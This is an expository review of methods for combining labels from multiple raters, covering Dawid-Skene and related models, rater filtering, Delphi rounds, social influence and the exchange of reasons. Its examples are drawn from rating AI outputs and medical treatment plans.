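*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that for yes-or-no labels, swapping every true label and reversing the error rates to match would fit the votes equally well. It is therefore impossible to tell from the votes alone whether a group of raters is good or consistently wrong. Telling the two apart requires assuming that the raters, or at least one named rater, do better than chance.

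Multiplying the chances together also assumes conditional independence, which means that for a given true label, one rater's mistake doesn't change the chance that another rater makes a mistake. If two raters learned the same outdated dosing limit, the assumption fails and the model counts one piece of evidence twice.

### Allowing for difficult items

The original model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard to judge. For example, it assumes that a reviewer is as likely to catch an obvious tenfold overdose as a dose that is wrong only for patients with weak kidneys.

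Later models add a difficulty for each item. Many borrow from item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between a person's ability and an item's difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

In a logistic model that subtracts an item's difficulty from a rater's ability, a rater with an ability of 1 is right 73% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 0, and 27% of the time on one with a difficulty of 2. GLAD, a well-known model from 2009, instead multiplies ability by a measure of how easy the item is. Its better-than-chance raters fall to guessing on the hardest items but never do worse, so GLAD can't represent an item that misleads good raters into being wrong more often than right.

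*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on six sets of crowd labels with known answers. The scores below are F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The last column is for a model with both error tables and item difficulty.

| Task | Average labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Tables and difficulty |
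|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike animals | 5.0 | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
| Music genres | 4.2 | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.786 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 5.6 | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.917 |
| Whether one statement implies another | 10.0 | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| Simple images, many labels | 51.4 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Simple images, few labels | 3.0 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.915 |

The Dawid-Skene model clearly beat majority vote on the first three tasks, by about 3 to 8 points. Its lead on the fourth could be due to chance, and it did slightly worse on the last. Adding difficulty to the model made little further difference. None of the tasks involved judging AI outputs, but it is fair to expect a gain of a few points on similar work without extra rater time.

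Simulations suggest that Dawid-Skene's advantage over majority vote depends on the kind of mistakes annotators make. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), five expert and seven mediocre simulated annotators supplied three votes per item. Majority vote recovered 85.4% of the labels and Dawid-Skene 88.7%. When two of the twelve annotators were hostile and errors depended on the true label, majority vote recovered 79.4% and Dawid-Skene 88.1%.

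The advantage tends to shrink with more votes per item. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a study of how to combine labels when comparing AI systems, found that the methods converged when each item had many labels, and that hard items increased the error of every method. *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2023) cites earlier work in which many sophisticated methods did no better than majority vote on datasets that commonly had at least five labels per item. But the models did help on the animal and film tasks, which also had about five labels per item. A project with five raters would have to test the models on its own data.

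Burrell and Schoenebeck also tested the models' assumptions on seven sets of yes-or-no labels with known answers. They shuffled the true answers 999 times to see what patterns chance alone would produce. In all seven sets, workers' accuracy varied with the true answer more than chance could explain. The typical worker's accuracy differed between the two answers by 41 percentage points for pictures of birds and by 7 for film reviews. This favours error tables over the single accuracy figure per rater used in the weighted vote above.

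The plain Dawid-Skene model fitted three of the sets best, and a simple model that included item difficulty fitted the other four best. When difficulty varies, mistakes cluster on the hard items, so the Dawid-Skene model's independence assumption fails even if the raters have nothing else in common.

Burrell and Schoenebeck found a distinct cluster of much better workers only for the bird pictures. Elsewhere, the best workers were not far ahead of the typical worker. The case of one 0.9 rater among four 0.6 raters may therefore be unusual in a crowd doing simple tasks. It may be more common on specialist panels, where one member might know about kidney dosing when the others don't.

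### Spammers and dissenters

Some paid raters click through a task without reading it. MACE, a widely used model from 2013, accounts for this by assuming that on each item a rater either gives the correct label or "spams" by answering from a personal habit, such as always choosing "no". It estimates how often each rater spams, and projects can use these estimates to weight votes or remove the worst raters.

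Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues found in *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) that removing low-ranked raters is risky. They used two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers. In the first, 19 of the 123 people who rated 350 items for harmful language were spammers. In the second, 40 of the 207 crowd workers who answered 16 questions about their working lives were spammers. The researchers ranked the raters by MACE, by average kappa with the other raters, and by CrowdTruth, another quality score based on agreement. They then removed more and more of the lowest-ranked people.

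The filters often removed genuine raters who disagreed with the others. On the harmful-language data, MACE and kappa identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody, but only when they removed no more than about 4% of raters. On the survey data, no filter ever did better than removing nobody. Once filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine raters.

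The filters failed partly because they looked for the wrong behaviour. Most spammers gave answers much like everyone else's. The few who stood out were less random than genuine raters, because they gave nearly the same answer every time. Someone who always picks the most common answer will agree with others fairly often, while a thoughtful person with an unusual view will not.

Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only these two usable. Both were about opinions, so the result may be weaker for questions with a correct answer. Filtering raters by agreement is still risky for those questions, because a rater who keeps finding errors that everyone else misses will have a low agreement score, and the filter might remove the project's most valuable rater.

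### Subgroups with different answers

Dawid-Skene, GLAD and MACE all assume that each item has one true label, so they treat disagreements that come from differing values as mistakes. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied Dawid-Skene to the same harmful-language ratings and found that it collapsed the spread of opinion that the study's models were meant to learn.

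*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) offers a compromise. Its model, also called NUTMEG, is similar to MACE but gives each item a separate true label for each subgroup of raters. When one subgroup consistently differs from the rest, the model treats the difference as real, but it treats a rater's disagreement with their own subgroup as a sign of carelessness.

NUTMEG was tested on simulated data with 150 raters, about a fifth of them from a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. Majority vote, Dawid-Skene and MACE recovered the larger group's views well. As the two groups disagreed on more items, these methods recovered the minority's views steadily less well, while NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups. Its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which counted some of the group differences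 as poor work.

In simulations, NUTMEG needed more labels per item to recover the views of smaller minorities. Five were enough for 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of the raters, but more than 15 would have been necessary when it made up 10%. The simulated raters' behaviour fit the model's assumptions exactly, which favoured NUTMEG. On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels matched different groups' judgments of politeness better than those trained on other labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

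Ivey and colleagues divided their real raters by age, gender, race and education. Expert panels might divide along professional lines instead, but they are often too small. The three psychiatrists described earlier had three different philosophies, so each would be a subgroup of one. Without other members of the same subgroup for comparison, the model could not distinguish a consistent difference in values from consistent error.

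### When most raters are wrong

These models estimate each judge's reliability from other items, so their answer on one item can differ from the majority's. They fail when most judges repeatedly make the same kind of mistake.

Suppose five raters judge 100 treatment plans. All five reject 20 plans with obvious errors and accept 60 sound ones. The other 20 have subtle dosing errors that only the fifth rater notices, so the majority accepts 80 plans and rejects 20. The Dawid-Skene procedure starts from that vote, so its error tables show no mistakes by the first four raters and show the fifth wrongly rejecting 20 of the 80 accepted plans, or 25%. Relabeling the plans with these tables gives the majority's labels again, so the procedure stops with the best rater ranked last.

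Adding difficulty does not solve this. The votes are equally consistent with four good raters and one who is too strict, or with one good rater and four who miss dosing errors. No formula can distinguish between these explanations from the votes alone.

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a general weakness of EM methods on questions that most workers get wrong. It cites ZenCrowd, a system that used crowd workers to match names in text to the right people or things. ZenCrowd's precision never rose above 85%, however many workers it used. A mix of easy items and items that most raters get wrong can produce such a ceiling. If raters are right 90% of the time on nine items in ten but only 20% of the time on the tenth, a single rater is right on 83% of all items. A majority of five is right on about 90%, and adding more raters will not raise that figure.

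One remedy is to mix in test items with known answers. A project could take sound treatment plans, change a dose in some of them, and see who notices. The fifth rater's rejections would then prove correct and could be weighted properly in the model. This works only for errors that the organisers think to include. The other remedy is to let the rater who noticed something tell the rest. Drapeau and colleagues did this and report 84% accuracy when raters exchanged arguments, compared with 64% for an EM method at the same cost.

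Shared mistakes can also make the models overconfident. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, studied groups of AI judges, whose errors tend to coincide because they have similar training data and designs. They constructed a three-judge case where a method that assumed independence chose the wrong label with near certainty, even though it had each judge's accuracy exactly right. They also proved that in some conditions such methods keep making a fixed share of errors however many judges vote. The proofs would apply to people whose errors were linked in the same way, but the experiments provide little evidence about how closely human errors are linked.

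### Which round's labels to use

A Delphi panel produces two or more labels per person for each item. It would be a mistake to give all of these labels, or just the final ones, to a model like Dawid-Skene, because panelists give their later labels after seeing other people's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that votes that influence one another are not independent, even after accounting for shared evidence and circumstances.

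The error from assuming independence can be large. Suppose five raters, each right 70% of the time, all accept a plan, and the starting odds are equal. If they decided independently, the probability that the plan is acceptable is 98.6%. If four of them followed the fifth, it is 70%. Most panels will fall in between, but a model that assumes independence would give 98.6% every time. Over many items, it would also raise its estimate of each rater's accuracy, because conformity makes the raters agree more often.

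Only first-round labels, given before any feedback, are suitable for these models. If panelists complete both rounds on one plan before they start the next, the feedback can affect their first answers on later plans. It may make them better raters, but it will also make them more alike. Collecting every first-round label before sending out any feedback avoids this problem.

The final labels are still useful. The panel can report them as a median, a vote count or a spread. A researcher could combine several panels by treating each panel's final answer as a single vote with its own error table, if the panels had no contact with each other.

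Dawid-Skene also allows a stricter test of the second round, because it can turn a panel's first-round labels into an answer with no further work from the raters. If the panel's final answer is more accurate than its first-round majority but no more accurate than the Dawid-Skene answer, the model could have improved accuracy at least as much without a second round. On the example timings, a five-person panel also has to be more accurate than eight independent raters whose votes are combined with the same model.

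## What further rounds do to a group's judgment

Panelists' answers usually move closer together from one round to the next. This makes the panel look more certain, but its average may be no closer to the truth. Whether the average improves depends on which panelists change their answers and by how much.

### Convergence and accuracy

Suppose three raters score a report by an AI system out of 10. They give it 2, 4 and 9, and the correct score is 4. The mean is 5. Each rater learns the mean and moves some fraction of the way towards it:

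new score = old score + w × (mean − old score)

A rater keeps the old score if w is 0 and adopts the mean if w is 1. If all three raters move halfway (w = 0.5), the new scores are 3.5, 4.5 and 7. The mean is still 5 because every score's distance from it shrinks in the same proportion, so the distances above and below still balance. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, falls to (1 − w)² of its old value, which is a quarter here.

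Now suppose that the rater who gave the correct score keeps it while the other two move halfway.

| | Scores | Mean | Error of the mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | 1 | 8.67 |
| All three move halfway | 3.5, 4.5, 7 | 5 | 1 | 2.17 |
| The rater at 4 stays | 3.5, 4, 7 | 4.83 | 0.83 | 2.39 |

The scores converge about as much in both cases, but the mean improves only in the case where the rater at 4 stays. In general, the mean moves towards the side where people change their scores less. On a single item, the mean can improve by luck. If the rater at 2 had held firm instead, the mean would have fallen to 4.5, even closer to the truth, although 2 is a worse score than 4. Over many items, lucky and unlucky shifts cancel out, and showing raters the average improves the mean only if better-informed people tend to move less.

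They would do so if everyone knew how accurate they were. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, give the best weight for a person to put on the average of the others, assuming that the errors are independent:

best w = person's error variance / (person's error variance + error variance of the others' average)

If a rater's error variance is 4 and the error variance of the others' average is 1, the rater should move 80% of the way toward that average. If the variances are reversed, the rater should move only 20% of the way. Even an expert therefore gains some accuracy by taking the others' average into account. But raters have to guess their own accuracy, and a good rater who lacks confidence will move too far.

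The same logic applies to votes. At least two of the four raters who accepted the faulty treatment plan would have to change their votes to correct the four-to-one result.

Convergence does make the average individual more accurate. Pilgrim and Becker start from the identity that the individuals' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance. When all three raters move halfway to their mean, their average squared error falls from 9.67 to 3.17, although the mean is no more accurate. They also reanalysed 2,236 group estimates from six earlier papers and found that the variance fell in 90% of them. In most of the conditions they examined, people who revised were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their group's mean got worse. A project that checks only the accuracy of individual raters could therefore report a gain from a second round even if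 its combined labels were no more accurate.

### Dalkey's almanac experiments

In 1968, Dalkey ran a series of experiments at RAND to test whether rounds with feedback improve a group's answer. The panelists were paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. They answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They could make an informed guess but did not know the answers, and their first estimates for the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. After each round, they saw the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and estimated again.

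Between the first and second rounds, the median became more accurate on 89 questions (40%), stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51. It improved on 64% of the questions where it changed. In each of the 11 groups, the median improved on at least as many questions as it worsened on. This is good evidence of a real gain, though Dalkey thought its size unimpressive. He compared first answers with second ones, so some of the gain may have come from thinking again rather than from the feedback.

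Dalkey noticed that convergence alone could not explain the result. If everyone moved to the median, the median would stay where it was, so some people must have crossed it. He separated the "holdouts", who kept their first answers, from the "swingers", who changed theirs. Holdouts tended to start closer to the median and closer to the truth. As the swingers moved towards the group's average, the average moved towards the holdouts and usually improved, much as it did when the rater at 4 stayed put.

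This accounted for only part of the gain. People also moved further when their first answer was further from the truth, even if it was no further from the median. Nobody had told them the truth, so they must have had some knowledge that their first answers did not reflect. Perhaps they could tell whether their own answer had been a wild guess or a careful one. But Dalkey found that the "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the true answer.

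As a result, the spread of answers fell by more than the error did. In the first round, average error rose in proportion to the spread, so a wide spread was a useful warning. After feedback, a given spread went with a larger error than before. Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. This is another reason to measure disagreement before any feedback.

When a group's first median was already very close to the truth, revision after feedback moved it away on average. Dalkey suggested skipping the second round on such questions if they could be identified, and thought that the spread of first-round answers and the panelists' ratings of their own competence might help identify them.

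His most favourable result came from a group of 30 who gave a low, a middle and a high estimate for each question. Their median improved on 10 questions and worsened on one. There was no control group, but asking for a range takes little effort and may prompt people to consider how unsure they are before they see anyone else's answer.

In the same data, larger groups were more accurate and more reliable. When Dalkey drew groups of different sizes from the first-round answers, the average error of the median kept falling up to the largest size, 29. The medians of two separate groups also correlated more closely as the groups grew from 3 members to 11. He did not test whether a second round was a better use of time than a larger group.

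### Delphi panels and statistical groups

A statistical group is a set of people who never interact and whose answers are combined. In their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi panels did better than statistical groups, two in which they did worse and two in which they tied. However, many of the 12 favourable results were weak.

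| Delphi compared with a statistical group | Studies |
|---|---|
| Significantly more accurate | 5 |
| More accurate more often than not, or without statistical significance | 5 |
| More accurate only in some conditions | 2 |
| No substantial difference | 2 |
| Less accurate | 2 |

Two of the five significant results may come from the same data. The two conditional results give some idea of when rounds help. In 1971, Jolson and Rossow tested panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Over the rounds, the panels became more accurate on questions in their own field but less accurate on others. In an experiment by Parenté and colleagues, rounds improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would.

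In one of the ties, all the panelists had the same information, so they had little to learn from one another. This could easily happen with AI outputs if every rater has the same training and reads the same text. Rowe and Wright recommend choosing experts with different knowledge. For the treatment plan, that might mean including a pharmacist.

Two studies found fairly clear losses in accuracy after further rounds. In 1973, Gustafson and colleagues found that Delphi panels ended up less accurate than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items, and less accurate than separate statistical groups on six of eight. In 1982, Boje and Murnighan found that panels got worse over the rounds on three of four items.

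A count of studies gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one and leaves out the extra time that further rounds take. Many of the studies compared a panel's final answer with its own first-round average, so the Delphi result required two or more judgments from each person, while the statistical result required one. Rowe and Wright accept that the gains are not always large and may not justify the time and expense.

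Another low-effort alternative is to ask people to judge again without showing them any feedback. Rowe and Wright cite two studies that included control groups like this, one by Boje and Murnighan and one by Parenté and colleagues. In these comparisons, feedback either did not improve the results or made them worse. If a second look is enough, a project can skip preparing feedback and keep its raters independent of one another. Rowe and Wright attribute the poor results to the usual practice of giving only averages as feedback. The next section covers tests of written reasons as feedback.

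### The number of rounds

The few studies that measured accuracy round by round suggest stopping early. In a 1975 experiment by Brockhoff, accuracy rose until the third round and then fell. Erffmeyer and colleagues found in 1986 that quality improved until the fourth round and then stopped improving. In one of Dalkey's smaller experiments, with groups of five, answers were most accurate in the second round. Rowe and Wright conclude that three rounds are generally enough, but say the evidence is limited.

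The simple model would predict diminishing returns. Panelists learn where everyone else stands from the first summary, while the next one mostly shows how the others reacted to the first. Unless someone adds a fact or an argument, later rounds provide little new information.

Each round also gives panelists another chance to leave. Rowe and Wright point out that accuracy should rise if the worst panelists drop out, but that the people who leave may just be the busiest or least patient. Dropout can look like convergence. If the rater who gave the report a 9 leaves, the remaining scores are 2 and 4. The variance falls from 8.67 to 1 without anyone changing a score, and the mean falls from 5 to 3, which is as far from the truth as before. Researchers should therefore compare rounds using only the people who completed all of them, and report how many left.

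### Sackman's critique

The harshest criticism of repeated rounds came from Sackman at RAND, who reviewed about 150 Delphi studies and argued in 1974 that their consensus was "specious". In his view, showing panelists the median in effect gives them the "correct" answer, because they know the organisers will publish it as their best estimate. He also objected that adding feedback changes the question, so answers from different rounds are not comparable.

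He drew on an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. People sat in a dark room, watched a fixed point of light and estimated how far it moved. The light seems to drift because the eye has no frame of reference. People who had judged alone gave quite different estimates, but these converged within a few group sessions, even though the light never moved.

Another of his examples was a 1938 study by McGregor, in which 246 people predicted the US Communist Party's membership for the following year. With no information, the middle half of their predictions ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. After seeing membership figures that were five times too large, they predicted again and agreed closely on a number several times too high, with the middle half running from 160,000 to 180,000. In a separate group that saw the correct figures, the middle half ran from 33,000 to 38,000.

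These examples show that people can converge on a wrong answer, but neither matches a Delphi panel closely. Sherif's subjects had no knowledge that could have led them to the truth, and McGregor's believed they were looking at real statistics. Sackman's account explains Dalkey's convergence better than it explains his accuracy results. If the students had only drifted towards the median, the median would not have moved, but it did, and it improved nearly twice as often as it got worse.

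Sackman's complaint about haste applies more directly to rating work. As a panelist in a study for Bell Canada, he timed himself and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each. He told the director that he had no confidence in such judgments. When panelists make snap judgments, a second round gives them little to learn from because nobody has looked closely enough to find anything.

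He concluded that companies and governments should stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had validated it. He acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. He also did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods, so he could not show that they would have done better.

Rowe and Wright reply that laboratory studies have mostly tested a weakened version of Delphi. The panelists were students rather than experts, the questions came from almanacs, and the feedback was an average without reasons. This is a fair objection to the negative results, but it applies equally to many of the 12 favourable studies. A full version would plausibly do better, but that prediction still needs to be tested.

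### Social influence and the accuracy of crowds

Since 2010, researchers who study the "wisdom of crowds" have run similar experiments with better controls to test whether a crowd's average gets worse when its members can see one another's estimates. They have reached apparently opposite conclusions.

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. The students answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Depending on the question, they saw the mean of the group's last estimates, everyone's estimates, or neither. They earned money for accurate estimates but not for agreeing with the others.

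Groups that saw other people's estimates converged strongly, but their collective error did not fall significantly. Groups that didn't see others' estimates hardly changed. Feedback also made students more confident than those who revised alone, although their group was no more accurate.

The range of answers also became a worse guide to the truth, and anyone who took a narrow range as a measure of certainty would be misled. In the three-rater example, the first scores run from 2 to 9, which includes the true score of 4. If everyone moves halfway to the mean twice, the scores become 4.25, 4.75 and 6, and the true score falls outside the range. Lorenz and colleagues found the same tendency: after feedback, the truth lay nearer the edge of the group's estimates.

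The study's title overstates the damage to the average, since the collective error fell slightly. Lorenz and colleagues suspect the shape of the distribution explains this. A few enormous guesses had pulled the mean far above most of the other guesses. On the murder question, the true number was 198, the median first estimate was 170 and the mean was 838. Most people had guessed too low, so showing them a mean that was much too high moved them in the right direction.

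Becker, Brackbill and Centola published a larger experiment in 2017, with 1,360 people recruited online. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes it in detail. People estimated quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar, and revised their estimates twice. In one kind of group, all 40 members had the same number of connections, and each saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to. In the other, one central member had far more connections than the others. Control groups revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

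In the groups with equal connections, the standard deviation of the estimates fell by 43%, the average individual's error by 23% and the error of the median by 12%. The mean improved too, because more accurate people revised less. According to Government Executive's *Groups Are Often Smarter Without 'Opinion Leaders'* (2017), the control groups did not improve. Groups with a central member were as likely to get worse as to get better, since the outcome depended on whether that person was right. A Delphi summary that counts every panelist equally is closer to the groups with equal connections than to those with a central member.

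The two studies may conflict partly because the Zurich experiment was small. Becker calculates that it was too small to detect the kind of improvement he expected. He also cites a reanalysis of the Zurich data by Madirolas and de Polavieja, which found that people with more accurate estimates had revised less there too. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (Madirolas and de Polavieja, 2015) proposes using this pattern by identifying people who resist influence and relying on their estimates, which would help only where those people tend to be right.

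The effect of further rounds also depends on how the first estimates are distributed. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, including the Zurich study and the one by Becker and colleagues. When the first estimates were roughly symmetrical, groups in which everyone had similar influence were more accurate. Groups with unequal influence did better when a few estimates were extremely high, because a plain mean gives those estimates too much weight. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) extends this argument to open discussion, where talkative members become central.

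Scores given to AI outputs are less likely to have this problem, because nobody can give an answer a thousand times too high on a five-point scale. But this also means a panel can't count on a distorted mean happening to move raters closer to the right score. The improvement has to come from better-informed raters who keep their scores. Some evidence suggests that professionals behave this way. In *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, clinicians whose first assessments were less accurate made larger revisions.

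Further rounds are more worrying for yes-or-no labels than for numerical estimates. Becker cites research in which confident people were more often right only on questions that the majority already got right. He infers that further rounds may reduce a group's numerical errors but worsen its errors on yes-or-no questions. This was a conjecture, because he had found no experiments on simple exchanges of yes-or-no answers when he wrote.

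None of these experiments tested using the extra time for more raters instead of more rounds. Suppose the picture tasks had taken as long as the example rating work, with 10 minutes for the first judgment and 4 for each revision. Three rounds would take 18 minutes a person, so 40 people would use as much time as 72 single-pass raters. If all of the group's error were random, going from 40 people to 72 would cut it by about 25%, twice the 12% gain from feedback. But a group of 40 has already averaged out most of its random error, and adding people would not remove a bias they share with the group. A panel of five still has plenty of random error, so adding raters is a stronger alternative to a second round there.

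### When to stop

Most Delphi organisers end the rounds either when panelists agree or when their answers stop changing. Sackman (1975), in *Delphi Critique*, writes that the director usually continues until he or she decides that further rounds would bring little more convergence. Rowe and Wright prefer to stop at stability, when answers change little from one round to the next, even if they remain far apart.

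A consensus rule can stop a panel too early. If the rule requires 80% agreement, the panel on the treatment plan meets it in the first round with four votes out of five, and nobody reads the fifth rater's note about the dose. Items with a lone dissenter are among those that another round could help most.

On other items, a consensus rule can keep a panel going too long. If raters move towards the mean in every round, the spread of their scores will eventually fall within any limit, whether or not the mean is right. Sackman adds that by the third or fourth round, holdouts know they are keeping everyone at a tedious task, and even stubborn people may give in to end it. Rowe and Wright warn against forcing consensus on panelists who have good grounds for their different answers.

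A stability rule avoids both problems because it requires at least two rounds and allows a panel to finish divided. The organisers should check individual answers as well as the total, since a vote can stay at three to two while two raters swap sides. Stable answers can still be wrong, as they were in the Sherif experiment.

For paid rating work, the simplest rule is to fix the number of rounds before anyone sees the results. Raters then gain nothing by yielding, the facilitator can't stop at a convenient answer, and the cost is predictable. The evidence on accuracy by round supports using two or three rounds.

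## Feedback of scores compared with feedback of reasons

Organisers have to choose what panelists see between rounds. They can give score feedback, which is the group's average, spread or vote count, or reasons feedback, which is the arguments behind other people's answers. Scores take almost no effort to collect, while reasons take time to write and read, so reasons have to improve the final labels more than scores do to justify that time.

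### Two ways to change a rater's mind

A panelist may change an answer because most of the group disagrees, or because someone has pointed out a fact or argument the panelist had missed. Rowe and Wright call the first normative influence and the second informational influence.

Deferring to the majority is often sensible. Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and half of all outputs are acceptable. A rater who is outvoted four to one then has a 93% chance of being wrong. The treatment plan in the earlier example is different, because raters miss dosing errors far more often than they report ones that aren't there. A plan that one rater in five rejected had an 82% chance of containing such an error. The count is four to one in both cases, so the dissenting rater can't tell from the count alone whether to defer.

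The other four raters also learn little from the count. They know that somebody objected, but would have to reread the whole plan to find out why. If the objector writes that the dose is too high for a patient with weak kidneys, the others have one thing to look up.

Some made-up but plausible numbers show how much this could matter. Each rater again has a one-in-five chance of noticing the wrong dose, and anyone who notices it does not change their mind. If the others see a split vote, they reread the plan and each has another one-in-five chance of noticing the error. If they instead read a note about the dose, each has a 70% chance of accepting that the dose is wrong.

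| What raters see before the final vote | Chance that the panel rejects a plan with the wrong dose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% |
| The vote count | 23% |
| The note about the dose | 63% |

Feedback could not raise the figure above 67% unless panelists reread the output, because in a third of panels nobody initially notices the dose. The figure for the vote count is probably too high, since some dissenters would give in to the majority.

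But notes can also be wrong. Suppose only one plan in ten has a dosing error, and each rater wrongly rejects 2% of sound plans, perhaps because of an outdated dose limit. If raters also accept 70% of mistaken notes, the panel catches about 57 more bad plans per 1,000 but rejects about 79 more sound ones. If they accept only 20% of mistaken notes, the panel wrongly rejects about 17. So exchanging reasons is worth doing only if raters can tell good objections from bad ones.

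### Conflicting results from forecasting

Dalkey tested whether score feedback helped beyond giving people time to reconsider. One group of students revised their estimates after 24 hours without feedback, and the group's median improved on nine questions and worsened on nine. Another group revised after half an hour, also without feedback, and its median improved on four questions and worsened on seven. In a parallel group that saw the median and quartiles, the median improved on eight and worsened on five. The differences are small, but they suggest that reconsideration alone did not produce the gains in his main results. The controlled studies by Boje and Murnighan and by Parenté and colleagues, described earlier, suggest the opposite.

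Dalkey then tested the effect of sharing reasons. In the second round, students whose estimates fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers wrote down why. The experimenters summarised these reasons and sent them out with the new median and quartiles before the third round. A control group also went through three rounds but wrote its reasons only in the last one, so nobody read them. Sharing the reasons did not make the group's answers more accurate.

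Rowe and Wright reached a different result in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996). Some of their panelists forecast again without feedback, some saw means and medians, and some read other panelists' reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most among those who read reasons. In a later summary, Rowe and Wright reported that these panelists changed their forecasts less often than the others but tended to move towards the truth when they did. The others made larger changes that did not tend to improve their accuracy. One would expect this if people who see averages mostly move towards the group, while people who read reasons mostly learn from them. The summary gives no effect sizes, so the gain could be modest.

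Other studies also have conflicting results. Rowe and Wright cite a 1974 study by Best in which reasons and averages together led to more accurate judgments than averages alone. Boje and Murnighan also gave panelists some written arguments, but found no benefit. Rowe and Wright suspect that no form of feedback would have worked with those panelists and that task. They may be right, but the same explanation could easily be given for any unfavourable result.

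Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. One is that Dalkey's students were guessing at almanac facts, and most of them probably had no real evidence to share. He noted that none of his experiments fed back hard information, and warned against judging such information by the poor results of "piling opinion on opinion". A forecaster, or a rater who has looked up a dose, may know something relevant that others don't.

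Dalkey also collected reasons only from people with outlying answers. In his data, people who started near the median tended to be more accurate, so he was often circulating the arguments of the least accurate students. Rowe and Wright let every panelist explain. The outlier on the treatment plan happens to be right, so either rule would circulate the note about the dose.

Dalkey's students had also seen the median and converged towards it before they read any reasons, and they saw it again alongside the reasons. His experiment therefore tested whether reasons add anything to scores, while Rowe and Wright tested reasons in place of scores. Dalkey's test was small and none of the changes were statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that reasons never help, though it is good evidence that asking for them doesn't guarantee a gain.

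Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, argue that researchers should ask what leads individuals to change their opinions for the better. Wright and Rowe partly answer this question in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*. They say that a change of opinion after group discussion is most likely to be appropriate when the members are varied and the minority opinion has some protection.

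### Counterarguments or more votes

Labelling experiments are closer to the work of rating AI outputs. The most useful one for comparing costs tested MicroTalk, a system by Drapeau and colleagues in which crowd workers exchange written arguments. The workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a person had lived in a place. The task is harder than it sounds because the official guidelines have some surprising rules. For example, holding national office counts as evidence of living in the country, but working in a place does not count as evidence of living there. The researchers chose 20 sentences from those that earlier workers had most often got wrong.

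MicroTalk has three kinds of task. A worker first answers the question. If nobody has yet argued for that answer, the worker writes a justification. If an argument for the opposite answer exists, the worker reads it and can change their own answer. The extra work depends on how much the workers disagree. Five workers who all agree complete six tasks in total, because only the first has to write a justification. If two of the five disagree with the rest, the total can rise to ten.

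In one experiment, 51 workers only answered the questions and were right 59% of the time. Another 116 answered, justified their answers, and then read a counterargument from one of the most accurate workers in an earlier run. Their final accuracy was 71%. More than half of the 12-point difference between the groups was present before anyone read a counterargument, when the second group's accuracy was already 66%. Perhaps writing a justification made people more careful. Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the extra work drove away some weaker workers.

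The full system was much more accurate than extra votes. The researchers collected answers from 37 workers using MicroTalk and 68 who only answered, then simulated hiring different numbers of them on a fixed budget per question. As noted earlier, MicroTalk reached 84% accuracy, compared with 64% for expectation-maximisation at the same cost. A majority vote reached 58%.

"The same cost" means the same piece-rate pay, at five cents a task. The researchers set the rates to give roughly equal hourly pay, so pay is a fair but imperfect measure of time. A typical worker took 25 minutes for the 20 sentences in MicroTalk and 15 minutes when only answering. Some inaccuracy in the cost comparison would hardly matter, because extra votes stopped helping after three or four workers, and accuracy never rose above 65% however many more workers were simulated.

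This is the best evidence that exchanging reasons can work better than spending the same money on independent votes. It comes from questions on which many workers made the same mistake and could use a written rule to see why they were wrong. Counterarguments may help little on questions that no rule or fact can settle.

### Good arguments and bad ones

The 84% result also depended on choosing the right workers. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many people abandoned a correct answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong answer because of a good one. When a later version used the whole crowd, it did only about as well as independent answers at a budget of 30 cents a question.

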